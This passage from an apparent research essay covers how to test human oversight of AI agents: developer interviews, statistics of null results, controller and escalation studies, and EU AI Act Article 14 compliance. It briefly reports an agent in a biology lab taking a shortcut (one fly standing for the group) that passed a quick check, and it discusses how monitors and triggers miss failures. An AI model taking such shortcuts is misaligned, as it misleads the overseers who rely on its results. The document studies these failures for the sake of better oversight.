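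Logs record clicks and messages but not much of what reviewers read, ignore or decide in advance. Dhanorkar and Passi's interviews with 17 developers provide some of this missing information. Much of the developers' oversight took place before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, revised its plan and broke large tasks into pieces small enough to test. One wrote the central piece of code by hand after the agent repeatedly failed to do what was intended. Setting limits in advance is anticipatory supervision, while revising a plan before the agent may proceed is closer to approval.

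The developers rarely watched the agent work. Most never looked at its reasoning as it ran, and those who did usually skimmed it. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. On-the-loop supervision assumes that a person can usefully step in midway, but developers who did notice a problem often found it hard to correct. One said that an agent given new directions "doesn't get back on track", and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

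Most of the oversight the developers described came after the agent had written code. Reading the code was slow because they hadn't written it themselves, and after each correction they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed other parts. They also relied on plans and test results, scanned summaries for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the results agreed, which is reasonable only to the extent that the two agents make different mistakes.

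The 17 participants were experienced users describing their own habits in mid-2025, and 12 of them worked for the same company as the researchers. Agents now often take on much longer tasks, so the finding that people seldom watch may no longer hold. If it does, an error can do more harm because it has longer to spread.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe an error that a quick check afterwards would miss. (Passi also worked on the interviews, so the two studies aren't fully independent.) They observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. One agent was supposed to calculate the average speed of each fruit fly in a group and then average across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The researchers discovered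 the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked. Similarly, a payment agent could produce the right total for the day while paying two suppliers each other's amounts.

Examining the whole process can be impractical. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

The laboratory's lead researcher preferred to check a few telling signs. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so a plot of their positions should show two waves out of step. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds but can miss errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks normal.

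Reviewing can also become hard to sustain over months. The university tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed found reading the AI assistant's conversations repetitive, and mentioned it less and less in their weekly meetings. In week nine the researchers changed the review software so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions.

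The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page, and nearly all reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards. They still doubted whether their comments mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that interface design can't make up for a missing link between a reviewer's comment and the system's behaviour.

The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't show which changes helped. It also measured how tutors felt about the work, not how many errors they caught. The filter made reviewing more enjoyable because tutors could pick the conversations that interested them, but the assistant's mistakes may well have been in the ones they found dull.

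## Why a null result for one rule does not settle the question

Suppose a company tests a rule that requires a clerk to approve every payment to a new account. Its payment agent makes 5 harmful payments in 100 invoices without the rule and 4 in another 100 with it. The test finds no statistically reliable difference, which is called a null result. This result doesn't show that human oversight in general doesn't help.

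### The missing premises

Written out in full, the manager's argument has four premises:

1. With this rule, these clerks, this agent and these invoices, the test found no reliable difference in harmful payments.
2. The test would probably have found any difference large enough to matter.
3. Harmful payments are the only outcome that matters here.
4. Other rules, reviewers, agents and tasks would give the same result.

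The conclusion is that human oversight does not help. The company has evidence for only the first premise, and people who argue this way usually leave the other three unstated. If the test was large enough, the company can conclude that this rule made no important difference to harmful payments on these invoices. To conclude more than that, it has to assume that nothing else about the rule mattered and that every other arrangement would have failed too.

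The assumption about other arrangements is the hardest to defend. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so a test of one kind of approval is a poor guide to another. Small details can matter too. In a preregistered experiment with 113 people, Yan found that users of an assistant blocked 20.1 percentage points less unrequested activity when they wrote standing rules than when they approved each action. But they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, people approved 133 when asked. Rules limited to "allow" and "never" might have done better or worse, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

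### Four causes of a null result

A rule can fail to show a benefit for at least four reasons, and each has a measurement that helps identify it. The invented examples below use 1,000 invoices with and without the rule, except the last, which uses the manager's test.

| Cause | Measurement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| There was nothing to rescue | Oracle arm | The agent makes 2 harmful payments, and a perfect reviewer prevents both |
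| The rule fired at the wrong moments | Firing record | Of 50 harmful payments, the rule sends 3 to the clerk |
| Disruptions cancelled the recoveries | Cross-table of outcomes | The rule recovers 30 runs and disrupts 28 |
| There were too few runs | Confidence interval | The effect could be anything from 6.7 points less harm to 4.7 points more |

An oracle arm is an extra set of runs in which the trigger or the reviewer is always right. Researchers learn most by making one perfect at a time. If a perfect trigger with ordinary reviewers prevents little harm, but a perfect trigger with perfect reviewers prevents a lot, the company should improve its reviewing before its trigger. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they replaced an agent's second attempt with the correct answer, to see whether a weak intervention was limiting the results.

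A firing record shows when the rule fired and in which runs. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) tested four kinds of trigger for interrupting a coding agent. One kind fired when a running estimate of the agent's "frustration" and similar states passed a threshold. The estimate rose and stayed high, so these triggers fired on 39% to 83% of the actions in five runs. Another kind used a language model to judge each action, and the smallest model tested never fired. A trigger that fires almost constantly or never can't direct a reviewer to the moments when help is useful.

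Researchers also need a standard for calling a moment "wrong", and human opinion may be a poor one. Modgil had three trained annotators mark where they would intervene in a run of 56 actions. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, but no action was flagged by all three. Their overall agreement was 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The agent solved the problem by itself, so perhaps no intervention was necessary. This is only one run, but it is a good reason to judge timing by what happens after an intervention, for instance by replaying the run from that moment with and without it.

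The cross-table counts recoveries and disruptions separately. A rule with 30 recoveries and 28 disruptions has almost the same net effect as one that does nothing, but the company could look for what distinguishes the 30 runs from the 28 and narrow the rule to cases like the 30.

A faulty test can produce the same result as any of these causes. Modgil later found that the frustration estimate could not fall, because the code that should have reduced it over time never ran and no event could register as a recovery. The constant alarm therefore resulted from a fault in the test and provided no information about the agents.

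Liu and colleagues found another such fault when they tried their learned controller on simulated airline and retail customer service. The controller handed the conversation over at all 6,771 decisions, and its gain over the best fixed action was exactly zero. This happened because the researchers had cut their training conversations short, and the benchmark gives zero to any conversation that doesn't end naturally. Only a handover ended a conversation, so no other action could earn a score.

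An oracle arm that relies on replay needs to be checked against the original run, because comparing replays only with one another can miss faults. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored identical snapshots of an agent's environment several times. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states tested. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time, because the snapshots had not saved the position in the sequence of random numbers.

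### How many runs are enough?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect is really there. Suppose the approval rule halves harmful payments, from 5% to 2.5%, and the company runs 100 invoices in each arm. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.05 × 0.95/100 + 0.025 × 0.975/100) ≈ 2.7 percentage points.

To be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.3 points. The true difference is only 2.5 points, so the company will get a significant result only about 15% of the time, or about 7% with Fisher's exact test, which is stricter when events are rare. The manager's test was therefore very likely to find no significant difference even if the rule halved the harm.

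To find a suitable number of runs, the company can use the standard textbook formula for the smallest difference between two proportions that a test can detect with 80% power:

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of runs per arm and *p* is the average harm rate across the two arms. For a fall from 5% to 2.5%, *p* is 3.75% and *n* comes to about 900. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, it comes to about 4,700.

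| Runs per arm | Chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% | Chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 6% |
| 500 | 55% | 15% |
| 900 | 80% | 23% |
| 4,700 | Over 99% | 80% |

Real harm may be much rarer. If one payment in 2,000 is harmful and the rule halves that rate, the company needs about 94,000 payments per arm. A clerk who reviews 200 a day would take 470 working days to get through them.

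Repeating small tests doesn't help if people only count how many were significant. If nine companies each test a rule that halves harm, with 100 invoices per arm, there is nearly a one in four chance that none of them gets a significant result. Pooling the same runs would be enough to detect the effect about 80% of the time, provided the companies tested the same rule under similar conditions.

Small tests also overestimate the benefit when they find a significant one. With 100 runs per arm, a fall reaches significance only if it is at least 5.3 points, which is more than twice the true effect.

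Researchers can gain statistical power by running the same tasks in both arms or by running each task several times. In an example cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), taking more answers per question lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. Small effects still take many runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs of a coding benchmark, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 complete runs per agent. A 1-point improvement takes 36, because halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed.

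A null result is also weak evidence when the smallest change the test can reliably detect is larger than the largest possible improvement. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents trading in a market, found no significant benefit from prompting them to trade strategically. In its hardest setting, the typical error was 0.69 and the test could detect a change of 0.36, so the null result was informative. In an easier setting, the error was 0.28 and the smallest detectable change was 0.38, so the test could have missed even a prompt that eliminated the error. The manager's test has the same problem. With a harm rate of 5% and a detection threshold of 5.3 percentage points, it would often miss even a rule that prevented every harmful payment.

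Researchers can make these calculations before spending any money. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own outputs, left out one planned comparison because it would have produced only 60 to 90 of the relevant events per arm. The test needed about 249, so a null result would have been uninformative.

### Showing that a rule makes no important difference

A larger study can support a claim that a rule has little effect, but researchers need to analyze the results with an equivalence test. This provides evidence that the difference is smaller than a margin, which the researchers choose in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. An ordinary significance test can only provide evidence that there is a difference.

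The standard method for showing equivalence, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains, uses two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the rule lowers harm by at least the margin, and the other tests the hypothesis that it raises harm by at least the margin. If researchers can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they can claim equivalence. In practice, they check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

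Suppose the company considers a change of one percentage point important. The intervals below are invented.

| 90% interval for the change in harm | Reading |
|---|---|
| −3.0 to −1.2 points | The rule reduces harm by an important amount |
| −0.8 to −0.2 points | The rule reduces harm, but too little to matter |
| −0.4 to +0.6 points | The rule makes no important difference |
| −2.5 to +1.5 points | The test is inconclusive |

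If the manager's test had found 5 harmful payments in each arm, the observed difference would be zero, but the 90% interval would run from about −5 to +5 points. That range includes the possibility that the rule eliminates harm altogether.

Showing that a rule has little or no effect usually takes more runs than detecting an effect. With a harm rate of 5% and no true effect, the company would need about 1,300 runs per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a change of 2.5 percentage points or more in either direction. For a margin of one percentage point, it would need about 8,100 runs per arm.

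*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies the method to tests of how the software around a model affects its safety scores. The study's margin is two points, chosen as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. Only 4 of 12 comparisons on individual benchmarks met the standard for equivalence. One overall effect was statistically significant but within the margin, so it was probably real but too small to matter.

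Choosing the margin after seeing the data makes the test much weaker, because some margin will always be wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins this way but uses them only to state which effects its data exclude. It calls one result inconclusive because the margin was implausibly wide. In Yan's study, the assistant completed most of the required actions under all three permission designs, but Yan had not preregistered a margin, so did not claim that the designs were equivalent on this measure.

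### One controller, opposite results

An October 2026 study of a controller called SURE-Act shows how much the rest of a rule can matter. Liu and colleagues trained the controller to choose whether an agent should next ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. The agent, built on Qwen3-8B, then carried out a step of that kind. The controller was a small language model, so the study tested automated intervention with no human reviewer.

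They tested it on ToolSandbox, a benchmark that scores agents from 0 to 1 on simulated conversations in which they use tools. When the controller intervened throughout each task, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points, and the score was 0.071 lower than when the agent worked alone.

Liu and colleagues then added a preregistered stopping rule, meaning one they had fixed before seeing the results. If the controller chose the same kind of step three times in a row, it returned control to the agent for the rest of the task. With this rule, the same controller overrode the agent at 23% of decision points, and the score rose by 0.034. In a repeat of the experiment, the score rose by 0.039.

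If the researchers had tested only continuous intervention, they might have concluded that the controller was useless. An oracle comparison would have given them reason to doubt this, because choosing the best of four forced first steps with hindsight beat the best of four ordinary runs by 0.15. Intervention therefore had a lot of room to improve results.

Liu and colleagues compared five ways of limiting the controller, counting continuous intervention as one. Their main results averaged scores over random test splits, in which some families of similar tasks had more weight than others. When they weighted every family equally, three apparent gains became losses.

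| Rule | Average over test splits | Average over task families |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene throughout | −0.071 | −0.185 |
| Deferral rule | Gain | −0.066 |
| Cap on repetition | Gain | −0.097 |
| Deferral rule and cap together | Gain | −0.070 |
| Return control after three repeated choices | +0.034 | +0.030 |

Returning control was the only rule that kept its gain, and the 95% interval for that gain runs from −0.019 to +0.080. Under an equivalence test, this result is inconclusive unless a change of 0.08 would be too small to matter. The evidence that this rule beats continuous intervention is much clearer than the evidence that it beats no intervention.

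The study is also limited by its single benchmark and noisy training labels. The successful version triggered more critical errors than the agent alone, so it improved task performance but not safety. It is unclear how much the controller's choices contributed, since the benefit may have come largely from intervening less. A simple schedule that intervened about as often, but always with the same kind of step, scored 0.020 lower than the controller with its stopping rule, and the interval for that difference includes zero.

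### A preregistered rule that missed most failures

Jin and colleagues preregistered a rule for passing an agent's work to a stronger model, which again stands in for a human reviewer. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B attempted each task first. If its run ended with a visible problem, such as an error, no answer or an answer that was too long, the task went to the stronger model. The researchers calculated the results from saved runs of both models on the same tasks.

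| Stronger model | Weak agent alone | Escalation rule | Random escalation at the same rate | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 47.5 | 48.7 | 48.0 | 63.1 |
| Sonnet 5 | 47.5 | 48.7 | 48.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 47.5 | 48.6 | 48.3 | 70.4 |

The oracle escalated exactly the tasks that the weak agent failed. The rule did better than random escalation for the two Sonnet models but failed the success criterion Jin and colleagues had set in advance.

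The published oracle arm and firing record make the diagnosis unusually clear. The oracle gained 16 to 23 points, so many failures could have been fixed. The rule was almost always right when it fired, since 98% to 100% of the tasks it escalated were failures. But it caught only 11% of all failures, because most wrong answers came without any visible sign of trouble. The failures it caught were also unusually hard to fix. The stronger models fixed 22% to 23% of them, compared with 32% to 45% of the failures the rule missed.

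A different rule for the same models worked well. Jin and colleagues ran both models on 20 tasks with known answers from each benchmark, then used whichever did better for the whole benchmark. With GPT-5.6-sol as the alternative, this scored 57.4, compared with 53.5 for always using the stronger model, and cost 36% less, excluding the cost of labelling the tasks. The first rule's failure therefore didn't show that the stronger model couldn't usefully help the weaker one.

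### Is there always another rule to try?

A sceptic could fairly object that no finite set of tests can disprove the claim that some oversight rule would help. Whenever a rule fails, its supporters can blame the trigger, the reviewers or the sample size and propose another. But a company can test narrower claims, such as that a certain kind of intervention would improve its own agent's performance by at least five points.

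Testing an oracle that knows which runs will fail can rule out a whole family of rules. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), Vasudev and colleagues used an oracle that interrupted only runs that would otherwise fail, and it gained 3 to 8 points. If a company needs 10 points to justify the cost, better prediction of which runs will fail can't make that intervention worthwhile for those agents and tasks. This limit doesn't apply to interventions that give better advice or come at better moments within a run.

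Luck can inflate the estimated ceiling, which is the best score any rule in a family could reach. Jin and colleagues used an oracle to pick the best setup for each task. When they scored it on the same results it had picked from, it reached 58.1%, compared with 45.3% for a fixed setup. When it picked using one run and they scored its choices on two others, it reached only 49.2%. If even an inflated ceiling is too low to be useful, we can still safely rule out that family of rules, since the true ceiling is lower. But an inflated ceiling can also make further searching look more promising than it is.

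Null results can also add up to strong evidence against a kind of rule if the tests are good enough. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that a kind of rule halves harm from 5% to 2.5%. A null result from 100 runs per arm should lower that only to about 47%, but one from 900 runs per arm should lower it to 17%. Three independent null results from tests of the larger size should lower it to about 1%, while three from the smaller tests would leave it at 42%. The tests also have to differ in ways that matter, because three studies with the same exhausted clerks may all find no effect for the same reason. Null results across different reviewers, triggers and agents are harder to attribute to something other than the kind of rule being tested.

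Supporters who keep trying new rules also need a stricter threshold for significance. If someone tests 20 useless rules at the 5% level, the chance that at least one will show a significant effect is 64%. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for each of the 20. Detecting a fall in harm from 5% to 2.5% then takes about 1,700 runs per arm instead of 900. In Yan's experiment, standing rules blocked 14.5 points less unrequested activity than automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

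A rule chosen by searching through many candidates also needs a final test on fresh data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, searched combinations of 5,356 conditions for a rule that would stop a coding agent's failing runs early. The chosen rule wrongly stopped 1 of 34 successful runs in the data used for the search (2.9%) and 3 of 22 in new data (13.6%). These numbers are too small to establish that the error rate rose, but we would expect a rise when a rule has partly fitted the quirks of its training data. A company that relied on the first figure could greatly underestimate how often the rule would stop successful runs.

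A positive result for one rule is as narrow as a null result. SURE-Act's stopping rule gained 0.023 on new task families in one comparison, but when the rule required five repeated choices instead of three, the estimated effect was −0.007. The conclusion also depends on the measure. The early-stopping rule raised the share of successes among completed runs from 18.3% to 21.6% and used 34% fewer tokens, the units of text that determine a model's running cost. But the number of successful tasks fell from 22 to 19 out of 120, so the rule may suit a company that wants cheaper runs but not one that wants more successful tasks.

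### What a test report should state

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, includes the reasons for the sample size, the smallest detectable effect, corrections for multiple comparisons and any plans fixed in advance. For oversight, Zhu and Cai recommend measuring how well reviewers detect problems and intervene, how long they take, how mentally demanding the work is and whether the task recovers. The table below combines these items with the measurements needed to explain a null result.

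| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The complete rule, including what reviewers see, what they can do and when control returns to the agent | Changing one detail can turn a loss into a gain |
| The agent's version and where the tasks came from | Failures, recoveries and disruptions vary between agents and tasks |
| Who the reviewers were, their workload and what they knew about the test | People who expect errors may catch more of them |
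| The outcomes measured and the weight given to each, fixed in advance | Different weights can reverse the conclusion |
| The smallest effect that would matter, the smallest detectable effect and the planned number of runs | These distinguish evidence of no important effect from a lack of evidence |
| The failure rate without the rule, and how much it varies between repeated runs | The failure rate limits what the rule can gain, and the variation shows how much could be luck |
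| How often the rule fired in failing runs and in successful ones | A rule may miss most failures or interrupt mostly good work |
| The numbers of recoveries and disruptions | A net effect near zero can hide large effects in both directions |
| The result of an oracle arm, and exactly what the oracle could do | This shows whether a better trigger or reviewer could help |
| The effect with its confidence interval, overall and by type of task | An average can depend on a few kinds of task |
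| Reviewers' time and mental workload | A benefit may cost more than it is worth |
| Every rule tried, which were preregistered and which data were fresh | The best of many rules will look better than it really is |
| For replayed runs, how often an unchanged replay matched the original | A faulty replay can create or hide an effect |

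## What the law requires and how compliance could be tested

Most companies can choose whether to test their oversight rules. But EU law will soon require human oversight for some uses of AI, and regulators and courts will have to judge whether a company's oversight is good enough.

The main provision is Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. An agent that screens loan applications would be covered, though one that pays suppliers normally would not. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages as high-risk, but not software that only helps applicants fill in the form. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, so a lender can't avoid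 the rules by having a person make the final decision.

### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that buys a screening agent is a deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as of July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

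- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

The duty on automation bias is weaker than it may look because it concerns awareness. A loan officer can know all about automation bias and still accept a wrong recommendation.

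The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell loan applicants that they are subject to its use.

None of this applies yet, because the EU postponed it in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Lawmakers delayed them because the technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance weren't ready.

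Systems already on the market on the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that starts using an agent in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years. The exemption may depend on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

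### Approval or supervision?

For most high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't specify whether oversight must be human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop. A lender could have an officer confirm every refusal before it goes out, or let its AI agent send refusals while an officer watches and can reverse them. Either arrangement could give the officer the powers Article 14 requires.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where human approval is compulsory. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum work if the double check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

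Interpretations of the general rule differ. Baum and Laux classify oversight under Article 14 as on-the-loop control. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, usually recommends approval for high-risk uses in its non-binding guide, and warns that harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because AESIA uses "on the loop" only for reviewing actions after they have happened. Its warning therefore doesn't apply to a supervisor who can stop a refusal before it goes out.

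A draft European standard may not settle the question either. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft, divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. These categories describe when a person looks at the system's work, but not whether the system has to wait for an answer.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, is similarly open. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits both semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further input. An operator supervises some of the autonomous weapons and can override them. Senior officials must approve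 many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A person may therefore exercise the required judgement when deciding where and when to use a weapon, without approving each shot.

Political commitments are broader still. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These topics are still to be negotiated, and a country could promise human oversight in good faith while using approval, supervision or both.

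### Four conditions for effective oversight

If the law doesn't specify the form of oversight, a great deal depends on what "effectively" means. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions. The table applies these conditions to a loan officer.

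| Condition | What the officer needs | How it could be missing | Closest duty in Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to change the decision that really works | The refusal goes out before the officer's correction takes effect | Override and stop |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the application, the agent and the options | The screen shows a score but not the payslip the agent misread | Understand, monitor and interpret |
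| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | The officer is too exhausted to concentrate | Override and stop, and awareness of automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk to applicants | The officer's bonus depends on clearing cases quickly | Almost none |

Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and they summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". By the same reasoning, a lender can't make an officer responsible for the agent's mistakes just by naming the officer in a policy. For example, an officer who can't see the payslip isn't responsible for missing the error in it.

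The last condition, that overseers have fitting intentions, is the hardest to write into law, because the AI Act regulates what people do rather than what they want. TechDispatch (2025), a data protection briefing on human oversight, lists the belief that operators will have such intentions among its "wrong assumptions". Even a sensible safeguard can undermine them. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report every time they override the system may let a doubtful decision stand when they can't easily explain their objection.

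The four conditions help diagnose a failure but don't provide a pass mark. An officer needs "sufficient" knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much that is because it varies between uses. If "sufficient" means enough to reduce the risk, someone still has to find out whether the risk fell.

### A checklist and a test for the same lender

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor can go through a checklist, which is cheap but shows only that safeguards exist. Researchers can instead have overseers monitor the system for a set time and measure whether they detect and correct bad outputs. This is expensive and hard to standardise, but it shows whether the oversight works, at least under the test conditions. Langer and Baum also worked on the four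 conditions, so the two papers aren't independent.

Suppose the lender's agent reads applications and recommends granting or refusing each loan, and an officer must confirm every refusal before the lender sends it. The checklist might include items on whether someone has told the officers about automation bias, whether they have had adequate training and whether there is a stop button, much like the examples Langer and colleagues give. The lender could answer yes to all of them after one afternoon's training.

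In the empirical test, the lender gives its officers 200 recommended refusals, 20 of which are wrong. In one of those 20, the agent has read a fortnightly payslip as a monthly one. In this example, which uses invented results, the officers overturn 8 of the 20 wrongful refusals and 9 of the 180 correct ones.

The officers reduce the number of wrongful refusals from 20 to 12, so by that measure the rule helps. But they also grant 9 loans that the lender should have refused, which brings total wrong decisions to 21. Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a regulator might give more weight to the wrongful refusals. The lender might care more about the bad loans, which can also harm borrowers who can't repay them.

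The balance also depends on how many errors the test contains. If only 2% of refusals in ordinary work are wrong and the officers perform as they did in the test, they would correct 8 wrongful refusals and overturn 49 correct ones for every 1,000 refusals.

The checklist and the test would find different problems:

| Problem at the lender | Checklist | Test with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody covers for an officer who is away | Finds it, if the list includes cover | Misses it, because the test needs an officer present |
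| There is no stop button | Finds it | Misses it unless the test includes an emergency |
| The stop button doesn't work | Misses it unless the auditor presses it | Misses it unless the test includes an emergency |
| Officers confirm refusals without reading them | Misses it | Finds it, if they behave as usual during the test |
| The agent grants loans that people can't afford | Misses it unless the list covers which decisions officers see | Misses it, because officers check only refusals |
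| The agent unfairly refuses one group more often | Misses it unless the list requires a comparison of groups | Misses it, because officers see one case at a time |
| Officers become careless after six months | Misses it | Misses it unless the lender repeats the test |

The unfair refusals are also difficult to test because, as Langer and colleagues note, fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy all of them at once. Researchers can plant a misread payslip because everyone agrees on the right answer, but before testing whether officers detect unfair treatment, the lender or regulator would have to choose a definition.

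AESIA proposes a version of the planted-error test in which the provider builds in a "forced error" mode that produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to see whether overseers notice. AESIA wants this done only in test environments, because a forced error in live use could cause a real error. That makes sense for the insulin pump in its example, but a lender could plant invented applications in loan officers' normal work with little danger, because no real applicant could be harmed.

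The same guide shows how easily a test can turn into paperwork. It ends with a list of 32 documents that providers and deployers can prepare. The list includes a manual describing the forced-error function but no record of how the overseers performed.

### Should the law require outcome tests?

The AI Act may already partly require tests of human oversight. Under Article 9, a provider must test a high-risk system before selling it, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The testing must ensure that the system complies with a group of requirements that includes Article 14, on human oversight. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes these testing rules.

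A regulator could reasonably conclude that a provider needs evidence that people can oversee the system effectively. But Article 9 doesn't explicitly require a trial with human overseers. The loan officers work for the lender, not the provider, and Article 26 doesn't explicitly require the lender to test them. Banks can even fulfil the basic duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules in financial services law. The draft European standard has a clause on testing for automation bias, which might fill part of this gap. DIN took comments on the draft until October 2026, so the clause may still change. Even a final standard would create only a presumption of compliance, and Sterz and colleagues expect courts to decide whether disputed oversight was really effective.

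The main reason to require outcome tests is that oversight can fail badly even when every safeguard is in place. The testers in Anthropic's trial saw the dangerous commands and could refuse them, but they approved 86%. That arrangement would probably have passed a checklist. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, because a company can always justify its choice afterwards. Fixing a threshold in advance makes such a justification harder. Sterz and colleagues cite a stricter proposal from Ben Green, who reviewed 41 policies on human oversight and wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so.

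The most obvious objection is that the test is expensive. If ten officers each check 200 refusals at six minutes apiece, the test takes 200 hours of their time, not counting the time needed to design the cases and analyse the answers. That work needs people trained in experimental methods, whom a small lender is unlikely to employ. The lender may also have to repeat the test whenever the agent or the staff change, and the results may not apply to a lender with different customers.

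More money would only partly solve the problem of testing for rare harms. Measuring oversight's effect on them directly requires too many cases for most lenders, and planted errors cover only the kinds that someone foresaw.

A compulsory test also gives companies a reason to prepare for the test itself. If the regulator always plants misread payslips, providers will add a payslip warning and lenders will train their officers to check payslips, while other errors still get through. If the pass mark counts only wrongful refusals, an officer can get full marks by overturning every refusal. Regulators would need fresh, secret cases and limits on both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, which adds to the cost.

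These objections weigh against testing every deployer in full, but they don't justify relying on checklists alone. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That seems likely to miss the most worrying case, in which the lender passes every item and the officers still miss most errors. It would be better to test the systems that could do the most harm, plus some chosen at random.

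Providers could share the cost by running one large test with officers from several lenders. Each lender could then plant a few invented applications a month to check that its own officers perform about as well. Checklists would still be useful for things these tests rarely exercise, such as the stop button and cover for absent staff.
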